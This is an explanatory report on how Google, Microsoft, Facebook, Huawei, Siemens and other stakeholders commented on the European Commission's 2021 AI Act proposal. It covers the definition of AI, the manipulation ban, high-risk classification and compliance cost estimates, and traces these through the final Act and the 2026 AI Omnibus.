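# Corporate feedback on the European Commission's April 2021 AI Act proposal

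## The 2021 proposal, the feedback procedure and who spoke for each company

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted a much altered version in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In between, companies, campaign groups, trade unions and researchers tried to change the text. Many began by commenting publicly on the Commission's "Have your say" website, where anyone can comment on a planned or proposed EU law. The site had received about 300 comments on the draft by August 2021, including one each from Google, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), Huawei and Siemens. These companies commented more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had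 no rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can serve many different uses.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission set out to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission director responsible for AI, told a panel in May 2021 that her staff had drawn up "a list of use cases that we would like to be checked" before sale, according to Microsoft's account of the event, *Will the EU’s planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?*

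The 2021 proposal set out four levels of risk, with stricter duties at higher levels. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data. High-risk systems, for instance in education, employment or migration control, could go on sale only after a check. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes would have to let people know what they were dealing with. The Commission relied on voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, including spam filters and video games. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reproduces a diagram that oversimplifies the proposal by putting facial recognition among the banned uses. The proposed ban covered police use of real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions, and other remote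 biometric identification counted as high-risk.

The proposal treated AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first covered AI that was itself a product regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex II, or a safety component of one, if those laws already required an outside body to check the product. The second covered AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Siemens had an obvious interest in Annex II because it makes industrial equipment and trains. Annex III was more likely to affect cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, because a customer might use a general service for one of the listed purposes.

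A conformity assessment checks that the system meets the requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses in Annex III, the 2021 proposal let the company behind the system do this itself. It required an outside body for some biometric identification systems and for products that already needed one under their own safety laws. The Commission took the arrangement from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product safety law, under which a manufacturer assesses a product, declares that it conforms and puts the CE mark on it.

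Product law of this kind places duties on a manufacturer, which the Commission called the provider. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The 2021 proposal called an organisation that uses the system in its own work the "user", and the final Act calls it the deployer. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the software firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicants are neither. The proposal placed most of the duties on the provider, who also had to state the system's intended purpose. Google and Microsoft wanted to adjust this allocation more than any other part of the proposal.

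### Where the comments went

The public comments on an adopted proposal late in the Commission's work on it, but before Parliament and the Council have done most of theirs. The legal analysis *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (July 2021) explains that the Commission has a monopoly on policy initiative and that its proposal is only the first stage of a potentially long process. Parliament and the Council then each prepare their own amendments and negotiate a common version. The Commission takes part in those talks and may amend or withdraw its proposal, but it does not normally write a second draft in response to public comments. It summarises the feedback and presents it to the two legislators.

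A company that filed in the summer of 2021 was therefore writing mainly for members of Parliament and national ministries. National delegations had until 26 October to comment on the first 29 articles and four annexes of the proposal, and Italy's comments appear in a Council of the EU working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), dated 3 November. According to Schyns, the first Council compromise text followed in November 2021 and added general-purpose AI. Parliament named its two lead negotiators in December 2021, its members tabled thousands of amendments by June 2022, and the Council settled its position in December 2022. None of these bodies had to reply to commenters. Companies also lobbied them by other means throughout, so a later change that matches a request from 2021 is weak evidence that the submission caused it.

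Anyone inside or outside the EU could submit feedback. EPIC (2021), an American privacy organisation, sent comments on 6 August asking the Commission to remove broad exemptions and widen the bans. The British data protection regulator, by then outside the EU, lists this consultation among those by other bodies that it responded to. Contributors could type a short comment, attach a paper, or both. The website publishes the comment and any attachment with a reference number, the date and the country of origin. For organisations, it also gives the name, type, size and number in the EU's register of lobbyists.

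None of that establishes who wrote a paper, since the employee who uploads a file need not be its author. Some contributors named their authors. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) put six researchers' names on their reply, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, which they also released as a PDF. Companies more often give only the corporate name.

### Dates and numbers

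The feedback period opened on 26 April 2021. Sources disagree about when it closed, mostly because the deadline moved. One early notice gave 28 June, and *Have your say* (2021), from CEPIS, a European association of computing societies, gave 30 June. The Commission normally allows eight weeks from the day a proposal is available in all EU languages, and keeps postponing the closing date until then. This probably explains why the deadline moved. If so, the 6 August closing date implies that all the language versions were available on 11 June, about seven weeks after the Commission presented the text.

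The feedback period closed on 6 August 2021. The ICO, the British regulator, gives this date in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Kirk, Righini and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, give the same one. Some press coverage gave 8 August, a Sunday, without explaining the difference.

Kirk and colleagues counted 304 pieces of feedback. The same figure appears on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, but Kirk and colleagues wrote that text too, so it doesn't independently confirm the count. Private citizens filed some of the 304 entries, so the figure of "300 organisations" that appeared in the press is slightly too high.

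According to Commission staff figures, Belgium supplied the most comments, followed by France, Germany and the United States. Belgium's lead is weak evidence of Belgian opinion, since trade associations and foreign companies keep their EU offices in Brussels. Most replies came from organised groups. Radiologists and oncologists wrote through their professional bodies, Irish and German teachers through their unions, and evangelical churches through a European alliance. Nokia, Philips, BMW and Siemens also submitted comments. American respondents included IBM, Intel, OpenAI, Workday and the three companies covered here.

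### The larger consultation of 2020

The Commission had already consulted the public on AI once, after publishing a White Paper in February 2020. A White Paper sets out policy options before any legal text exists. The Commission accepted replies until 14 June and received 1,216, four times as many as for the 2021 proposal. Huawei, writing later in 2020, put the number of participants above 1,250. Respondents in 2020 answered a questionnaire with both numerical scales and open questions, so their views are much easier to compare than those in the free-form papers of 2021.

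Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used those answers to test whether businesses wanted something different from everyone else. They removed 460 replies that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Businesses and their associations made up 201 of these, about a quarter of them in technology. The researchers gave each respondent a score for concern by averaging six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination or threats to safety. They calculated a score for stringency by averaging six more answers, on the importance of mandatory requirements for areas such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Both scores run from 1 to 5. The group averages below come from regression models fitted to the respondents who answered enough questions, a little over 400 in each case.

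| Type of respondent | Number in sample | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (unions, public authorities) | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted lighter rules, and the gap in concern was statistically significant. Their stringency score of 4.18 out of 5 still indicates strong support for binding requirements. Technology firms' concern was about 0.4 points below that of other businesses, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on stringency (4.06 against 4.22). The predicted stringency score for a business fell from about 4.4 in the countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to about 4.1 in those with the strongest, and the gap between businesses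 and other respondents widened.

These results are good evidence of a general tilt but poor evidence of what any one company wanted from the AI Act, because respondents were rating broad ideas ten months before the Commission had a text. A firm could give human oversight the top mark while thinking that its customers should provide it, and the questions behind the two scores would not have recorded that view. The sample also leaves out foreign companies unless they reported an EU location, as the Japanese firm Fujitsu did. There is also some disagreement about whether to divide the respondents into business and everyone else. Lake (2026), in a master's thesis at Leiden University on the same consultation, found that opinion clustered around sets of shared beliefs that cut across industry and civil society.

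### The five companies

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Huawei had all taken part in the 2020 consultation on the White Paper, and people sometimes quote their papers from that year as if they were comments on the AI Act. Google's 45-page reply to the White Paper argued that many existing laws were already broad enough to cover AI, as Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020) reported that May. Its 13-page submission in 2021 proposed changes to definitions and roles, because by then there was a draft to amend. Google sent the Commission a third paper, on general-purpose AI, on 11 July 2022, at a different stage of the negotiations. Schyns obtained that paper through a freedom of information request.

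Microsoft publicised its 2021 submission more than the other companies did. About six months after the proposal, it summarised its requests in a blog post, *A Balancing Act*, and directed readers to a longer paper, "Microsoft's Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act". The post is a corporate statement with no individual author.

Cornelia Kutterer, then Microsoft's senior director for European government affairs, rule of law and responsible tech, presented the company's view in public while the feedback window was open. She spoke on 31 May 2021 at an online AI summit held by the news organisation POLITICO, on a panel with Sioli, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, and Dragoș Tudorache, who six months later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. Kutterer praised the Commission for how it had separated high-risk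 uses from banned ones. She criticised the provider's duty to define a system's intended use, because some "foundational" systems have "gazillions" of possible uses. Microsoft's written submission makes an argument close to this, but the similarity does not show that she signed it.

Facebook filed under that name because the company did not become Meta until late October 2021. Press reports on the feedback attributed Facebook's and Google's comments to the companies and named no officials. They mentioned Siemens only as one of the large European manufacturers that had replied.

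Angeliki Dedopoulou, a senior manager for EU public affairs at Huawei, wrote *AI in the EU*, an advertising feature that Huawei paid for in the *Irish Times* in 2020. The article describes the company's reply to the earlier consultation on the White Paper, including its support for self-assessment by companies and a voluntary labelling system. Dedopoulou was still waiting for the Commission's formal response to that reply, so the article is not evidence of who signed Huawei's 2021 submission or what it contained.

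## What should count as AI, and what the ban on manipulation covers

A product that was not an "AI system" fell outside the 2021 proposal altogether, so companies and governments looked closely at how the Commission had defined the term. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, quotes the definition in full. Article 3(1) covered software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". The software also had to pursue objectives set by people and produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

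- machine learning, in which software derives a model from data, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded, as in an expert system;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates probabilities as data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

### A simple case

Suppose a retailer wants to send its printed catalogue to the customers most likely to buy. An analyst takes last year's records and fits an equation:

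predicted spending = a + b × (orders last year) − c × (months since last order)

The analyst's software finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the squared errors, a method that Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. It then ranks the customers by predicted spending.

A regression model for catalogue mailings was an AI system under the 2021 proposal. Regression is a statistical approach, the analyst set the objective, and the predictions influence who gets a catalogue. Removing "statistical approaches" from Annex I might not have changed that, because regression is also a textbook form of supervised machine learning, which the annex's first group of techniques covered.

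Being classed as AI would have placed little burden on the retailer, because ranking customers for a catalogue was not on the high-risk list and so the main requirements would not have applied. A bank that used the same kind of equation to score loan applicants would have had to meet all of them, because Annex III listed creditworthiness assessment as high-risk. A broad definition therefore meant that companies would have to check a lot of ordinary software against the law, and that some of it would turn out to be high-risk.

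### What companies and their associations asked for

Google made the best-known complaint about the breadth of the definition in 2020, before the Act was proposed, in its reply to the White Paper. The White Paper described data and algorithms as the main elements of AI, and Google wrote that this definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope", according to Rappler. Press coverage of Google's 2021 submission focuses on who should carry the obligations and doesn't show whether the company repeated the complaint.

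Huawei also said in its 2020 reply that the definition should depend on how AI is applied. Microsoft's public summary of its 2021 submission covers roles, outcome-based requirements and monitoring after sale, but not the definition. Reporters noted that Facebook objected to the wording of the high-risk categories, but they mentioned no request from Facebook, Huawei or Siemens about Article 3(1). Only the files on the Have your say website could show what each of the five companies wanted from that article in 2021.

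The trade associations' position is much clearer. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents digital technology companies, called the definition "too wide" because it took in "basic" algorithms, so companies would have to assess software not conventionally regarded as AI. ZVEI (2021), the German electrical industry association, made the same point about long-established software for data analysis. European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by national AI associations, did too.

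They proposed different ways to narrow the definition of AI. Bitkom (2021) wanted to delete "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from Annex I. DOT Europe (2021), an association of online companies, wanted to exclude purely statistical systems and linear programming, a standard way of finding the best allocation of limited resources. BSA, a software industry alliance, asked the legislators to narrow the article and the annex, and to exclude tools that developers use to build AI but that are not AI themselves. BSA listed Microsoft and Siemens Industry Software among its members, but its paper is poor evidence of what either company wanted, since an association has to find a position that dozens of firms can accept.

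DIGITALEUROPE suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they evolve. That would have put a judgement about risk into the definition of AI, although the proposal already had a separate test for high-risk uses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), the employers' federation BusinessEurope preferred wording from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which referred to "intelligent behaviour" and "some degree of autonomy". A company would have had trouble deciding whether its software behaved intelligently, even though this wording sounds narrower.

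Industry was not unanimous on the definition of AI. Eurosmart, the digital security industry's association, called it too narrow in *Feedback on the proposal for an AI Act* (2021) because it covered software but not AI built entirely into hardware.

DIGITALEUROPE wrote on 10 August that the definition of AI covered many applications "even when they pose no major concerns around data, opaqueness, safety and reliability". Portugal's comments of 1 September, in a Council of the EU working paper, contain almost the same phrase. Portuguese officials may have taken it from the association, or both may have used an earlier text.

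Portugal also objected that all software is logic-based at some level, so the second group in Annex I could cover almost any modern program. It wanted to limit the annex to techniques whose outputs are uncertain, because it saw uncertainty as the main cause of AI risks. Under that test, the retailer's regression would probably still have counted as AI because its predictions can be wrong, but a program that adds up invoices would not have.

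### The case against a narrower definition

Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, also disliked defining AI by technique, but they wanted to keep the law's reach broad. Meeri Haataja runs a Finnish AI company, and Joanna Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin. They proposed defining AI by its uses and outcomes. Annex I would only give examples, and the law would also cover any automated system with similar outcomes.

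Their reason was that a closed list gives developers who want to avoid the law an incentive to use a technique that is not on it. They may pick something obscure when a well-understood method would do. This is a good argument against a closed list, but a weaker one against the deletions Bitkom wanted. Taking statistics off the list would, if anything, reward firms for using simple methods that outsiders can inspect.

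The better argument against those deletions is that an applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects is no better off because the bank used a regression instead of a neural network. If only the neural network counts as AI, the bank can avoid the high-risk requirements by choosing the simpler model, even if both models reject the same people. Simple systems can be harmful. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that a system for detecting benefit fraud violated human rights, and it based its ruling on privacy and transparency rather than on how advanced the technique was.

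The main thing the AI Act would add was a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale. Companies could answer that data protection and discrimination law already apply to simple systems, but those laws do not require such an assessment.

### The definition in the final Act

The legislators eventually dropped the list of techniques. The Council had already removed the statistical group in its position of December 2022. The final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It may also adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. The wording closely follows a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

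Recital 12 explains that machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches are techniques that allow inference. It excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The associations thus got the express reference to statistics removed and much conventional software excluded, but Bitkom did not get knowledge-based inference removed. The term "machine-based" also dealt with Eurosmart's complaint about hardware. Haataja and Bryson got an open-ended definition, but it still depends on how a system works rather than on what it does to people.

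It is hard to tell from the Act alone whether the retailer's regression "infers" anything in this sense. The Commission addressed such cases in guidelines issued in February 2025, days after the definition and the bans began to apply on the 2nd. The guidelines are not binding, as Malta's data protection regulator points out (IDPC, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

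The Commission excludes basic data processing and simple prediction, such as a forecast based on a historical average, from the definition. It also excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and mentions linear and logistic regression in that passage. It accepts that such models can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing.

The retailer can probably treat its ranking as ordinary software on this reading. The bank's position is much less certain, because the passage could exclude every regression or only regressions used for optimisation. Banks have long built credit scores with logistic regression, and the final Act still lists credit scoring as high-risk. If the Commission meant to exclude every regression, it has exempted a common method of credit scoring, which the legislators specifically wanted to regulate. Under the narrower reading,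 the bank's model may still count as AI.

The Commission consulted stakeholders before writing the guidelines. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies to 88 questions for the EU's AI Office. Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up just over 47 per cent of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6 per cent, and CEPS warned that the replies might not represent everyone affected. According to Whittaker's note for a law firm, *What do stakeholders think about the EU AI Act*, the guidelines on both the definition and the bans should evolve with experience.

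### Subliminal techniques and Facebook's question

The definition also determined which systems the bans in Article 5 could cover, and one of those bans particularly interested Facebook. The Commission wanted to prohibit AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. A related ban covered systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

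The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, illustrated the idea with a talking toy that coaxes a child into dangerous behaviour. The example fits the companion ban better, because a child can hear a talking toy and it is not obvious what would be subliminal about it.

Targeted advertising raises the same difficulty. People who see an advertisement usually cannot see the profile that led a system to pick it for them. The 2021 proposal did not define "subliminal", so it left open whether hidden targeting qualified. Facebook asked the Commission to clarify whether the ban covered targeted advertising. The company had good reason to ask, since advertising supplied about 98 per cent of its revenue in 2020, and the proposed maximum fine for a banned practice, 6 per cent of worldwide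 turnover, would have come to roughly $5 billion.

Even on a wide reading of "subliminal", most advertising would have fallen outside the draft ban, which required physical or psychological harm. An advertiser who persuades someone to buy overpriced shoes causes only a financial loss. The risk for Facebook lay in cases where a system steered vulnerable people towards, say, extreme diets. Facebook asked for clarity rather than an exemption, though it would presumably have welcomed one. DIGITALEUROPE supported a ban on particularly harmful practices but also wanted clear definitions, so that the ban would not cover acceptable practices by accident.

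The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit research group, wanted a lower threshold for what counts as subliminal manipulation. It argued that advertising technology that maximises clicks can become addictive and lead to poor mental health, misinformation or extremism. The draft ban would have been hard to apply to such a system because its operator wants clicks and may not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, and because the harm may build up over months without any single advertisement causing it.

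### Manipulation in the final Act

The legislators rewrote most elements of the ban:

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion of behaviour | Must be the purpose | May be the objective or the effect, and must appreciably impair an informed decision |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm |
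| Vulnerabilities in the companion ban | Age, disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Maximum fine for companies | €30 million or 6% of turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) |

Most of these changes move in the direction the Future of Life Institute wanted. A technique no longer has to be subliminal, its effect can be enough without a proven aim, and serious financial harm now counts. But the harm must be significant, and the system must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

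That last condition will be hard to prove. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* cites internal Facebook research that attributed 64 per cent of all extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools. The figure shows how people found the groups, but not how many would have joined without the recommendations.

Recital 29 of the final Act partly answers Facebook's question. Common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, "for example in the field of advertising", do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, using AI to personalise advertisements is likewise not inherently manipulative, provided that the system does not use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The guidelines' examples of prohibited systems include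 one that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty.

Targeted advertising is therefore generally lawful but has no blanket exemption, and many cases will fall between ordinary personalisation and predatory lending. Patricia García Majado, a legal scholar at the University of Oviedo, still considers the bans vague, according to the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025).

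## Which uses should be listed as high-risk, and at what cost

Under the 2021 proposal, only high-risk systems had to meet the main requirements and go through a conformity assessment. For most companies, what counted as high-risk therefore mattered more than the definition of AI and determined most of the law's cost.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the proposal set out two routes to high-risk status. Under the product route, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product regulated under Annex II, or a safety component of one, and the product required a third-party check. A safety component was a part that performed a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Section A of Annex II listed the laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. Section B listed those on cars, trains and aircraft, for which the Commission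 left the AI requirements to future rules under each sector's own law.

The second route covered particular uses in eight areas, which the Commission listed in Annex III:

- biometrics, such as remote identification of people
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic or electricity supply
- education, such as admissions and the marking of exams
- employment, such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal
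- essential services, such as credit scoring, public benefits and the dispatch of ambulances
- law enforcement, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend
- migration and border control, such as examining asylum applications
- justice, such as helping judges to research and apply the law

Only the uses named under each heading were high-risk, so software that marked exams was on the list but software that planned school timetables was not.

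Under Article 7 the Commission could add uses by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission could therefore have added another kind of hiring software, but not a social network's recommendation system. Clarke and colleagues asked for a broader power to add systems. The draft gave the Commission no power to remove systems from the list.

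### What the five companies said about the list

Facebook objected that the terms defining high-risk systems were too broad and would lead to overregulation. Press reports did not specify which terms, and they mentioned no request from Huawei or Siemens about the high-risk list. Google focused on who should carry the duties.

Microsoft asked for stronger rights for people affected by one listed use, remote biometric identification by police. The company had announced in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it, so strict rules would probably have cost it less than suppliers with police customers.

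The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) considered voluntary labelling, which Huawei had favoured in 2020, and a sector-by-sector approach close to what Siemens later wanted. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

### AI inside machinery

Siemens sells automation equipment to factories, where AI may be part of a machine that product law already covers. For example, a robot arm might work without a fence and rely on camera software, trained on images, to stop it when a person comes too close. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess the hazards, reduce them, document the design and declare that the machine conforms.

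The camera software performs a safety function, so it met the first condition in Article 6. It would meet the second if machinery law required an outside check. The Commission proposed a new machinery regulation on the same day as the AI Act, and that regulation would have required such a check for AI with a safety function. Together, the two drafts would have made the camera software high-risk simply because it was AI.

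Bitkom (2021) complained that the high-risk category was vague and that the proposal overlapped with the medical device rules and the draft machinery rules. In more detailed comments in 2022, Bitkom redrafted Article 6(1) so that an AI component would be high-risk only if the product itself was in a high-risk class. This would have made a large difference for medical devices, which EU law sorts into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Devices in class IIa and above generally need assessment by an outside body, so the Commission's test, which was based on that requirement, included many devices of only moderate risk.

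Manufacturers were still making this argument in February 2023. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), a joint statement, argued that existing product law was well suited to AI-enabled products and that the AI Act might duplicate or contradict it. The signatories wanted to limit the product route to products whose behaviour evolves.

The Commission had tried to avoid checking products twice by making the AI requirements part of the existing product assessment. The AI Act's requirements also differ from those of machinery law. Machinery law mainly covers whether a machine's arm stops in time, while the AI Act also requires suitable training data, which might include images of people crouching or wearing gloves. A careful engineer would test for such cases under machinery law anyway, so the manufacturers were partly right about the overlap.

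### Credit scoring and facial recognition

Equifax, which sells credit reports, and Mastercard opposed a blanket high-risk label for AI that judges creditworthiness, arguing that it would raise costs and make credit assessments less accurate. The claim about accuracy does not follow directly from the proposal, which did not forbid any scoring model and required high-risk systems to be accurate. Accuracy might still suffer if lenders kept an old model to avoid assessing a new one.

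Critics could point to many studies that had found discrimination in lending and in lending algorithms. Rejected applicants can rarely inspect the model, so they depend on someone else to check it. The Commission had itself weakened this argument by exempting small providers that built a scoring system for their own use, since an unfair rejection does as much damage when it comes from a small lender.

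NEC, a Japanese supplier of facial recognition, objected to labelling all remote biometric identification high-risk because compliance would be expensive. But the category already left out many of the more harmless uses, such as a phone checking its owner's face, because "remote" identification meant picking people out at a distance by comparing them with a database. NEC also thought the draft placed too much responsibility on providers and too little on users.

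NEC's critics thought the high-risk label was too lenient. The association AI Austria wanted the proposed ban on live police identification in public places to also cover identification from recordings and private companies acting for public authorities. It also wanted to remove the exceptions for particular crimes. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called for changes to the same ban and for more prohibitions.

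### Requests for a longer list and outside audits

Other respondents wanted to add uses to the high-risk list. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted it to include AI that sets insurance premiums or assesses medical treatments. Climate Change AI, a group of machine learning researchers, wanted an algorithm's carbon footprint to count towards its risk. *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), published by the European consumer federation BEUC in October, after the feedback period, also proposed adding AI used for insurance premiums, along with AI used in payment and debt collection services. BEUC wanted some principles, such as fairness, to apply to all AI systems, so less would have depended on whether a system was classed as high-risk.

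The Civil Liberties Union for Europe asked for an outside audit of every high-risk system and considered it unacceptable to leave the assessment to businesses that would profit from a favourable result. The Commission chose self-assessment because, according to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, auditors were only beginning to acquire expertise in AI. That is a good reason to phase audits in, but businesses that assess their own systems would still have a conflict of interest.

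### What compliance would cost

In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission estimated that the provider of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total would be €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

A supporting study ordered by the Commission from CEPS and two consultancies gave a higher figure. The researchers used the German statistical office's model, which breaks each duty into tasks and prices the working time. They calculated a cost of about €29,000 for a provider that was not already doing any of the required work, and closer to €20,000 once some of it had become normal practice. They estimated the worldwide cost at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion a year by 2025.

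The Center for Data Innovation reached a very different estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021). The center belongs to an American think tank that receives money from large technology firms. Its analyst Ben Mueller estimated that businesses would pay more than €10 billion a year by 2025, and that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. The US Chamber of Commerce cited these findings in its letter to the Commission.

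The largest difference between the estimates for a single firm is the quality management system. This is a company's documented set of procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correcting faults, and Article 17 of the proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have one. The supporting study priced it separately:

| Item | Estimated cost | In the Commission's estimate per system? |
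|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | Yes |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | Yes |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | No |
| Maintaining it for a year | €71,400 | No |

The highest set-up cost for a quality management system, plus a year's maintenance, comes to €401,400, almost exactly Mueller's figure for a small firm. Mueller confirmed that he had included the system in his figure. Commission staff replied that they had left it out because most companies making AI already had one, so counting it would be misleading.

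Each side is right about a different kind of company. A manufacturer of medical devices must already have a quality management system, and a group like Siemens can spread the cost over many products. A start-up with a single recruitment tool may have nothing comparable. If the tool is worth €170,000, the high estimate of the first-year cost is more than twice the tool's value. Spread over twenty such tools, that cost would be about €20,000 each. A firm that only buys a high-risk AI system avoids this cost, because Article 17 applied to providers.

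Haataja and Bryson replied to the center in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), accusing it of picking the biggest and scariest number from an EU report. They estimated a cost of about €13,000 per system for a company that deploys high-risk AI and has to provide human oversight. This covers a different duty from Mueller's figure, so the two do not contradict each other. They agreed that the costs needed more study.

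The totals also depend on how much AI is high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of applications to qualify, and the cost at 15 per cent would be three times the cost at 5 per cent. Mueller himself said the debate depended on this share. Neither forecast for 2025 came true, because the high-risk requirements did not apply that year and still do not.

### The list in the final Act

The legislators kept both routes and all eight areas, and moved the product laws to Annex I. Their main concession to complaints about breadth is Article 6(3), which exempts a system used for an Annex III purpose from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare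 for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring is profiling because it evaluates a person's financial situation from personal data, so the exemption is of little use to Equifax.

The final Act keeps creditworthiness assessment on the list and drops the exception for small providers. It instead excludes AI that detects financial fraud. That exclusion may matter more to Mastercard, which screens card payments for fraud. The doctors and BEUC got part of what they wanted, because the list now includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but no other kinds.

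The final text keeps remote biometric identification, which NEC wanted removed, on the high-risk list. However, it expressly excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. It does not include the wider ban that AI Austria wanted, so police may still identify people from recordings, with authorisation in most cases. The Civil Liberties Union's request for universal outside audits also failed. Even providers of biometric systems can assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards, which are technical standards recognised by the Commission. The Commission can now remove uses from Annex III as well as add them, but additions must still fall within the eight areas.

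### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June. They contain over 130 pages of examples, and WSGR, an American law firm, concluded that the Commission intended to apply the high-risk rules broadly. Software can be high-risk even if it only helps a recruiter decide, but software that merely organises the information in CVs may be exempt. If several AI systems feed into one decision, the Commission treats them as a single system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting its software into parts.

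Whether a system is high-risk also depends on context. A program that grades university students is high-risk, but a language-learning app that grades its users without leading to a qualification is not. AI that decides whether someone qualifies for credit is high-risk. Classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the intended purpose, but a broad disclaimer will not exclude a use that the product otherwise allows.

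### Siemens's complaints and the AI Omnibus

At the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said that most of a planned €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States. Turner reports in *Are EU AI Regulations Choking Our AI Potential?* that Busch blamed the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. He called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data. That is a poor description of the AI Act, which classifies machinery by its safety function.

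Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments* reports that he also objected to the AI rules adding bureaucracy to existing sector rules, much as Bitkom had in 2021. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported him. It is hard to know how far regulation drove the investment decision, since a company seeking changes to a law has an interest in blaming it.

By then the legislators were already negotiating the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, wanted them to move the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. If they could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA preferred the original text to a halfway solution.

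Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) and entered into force three days later.

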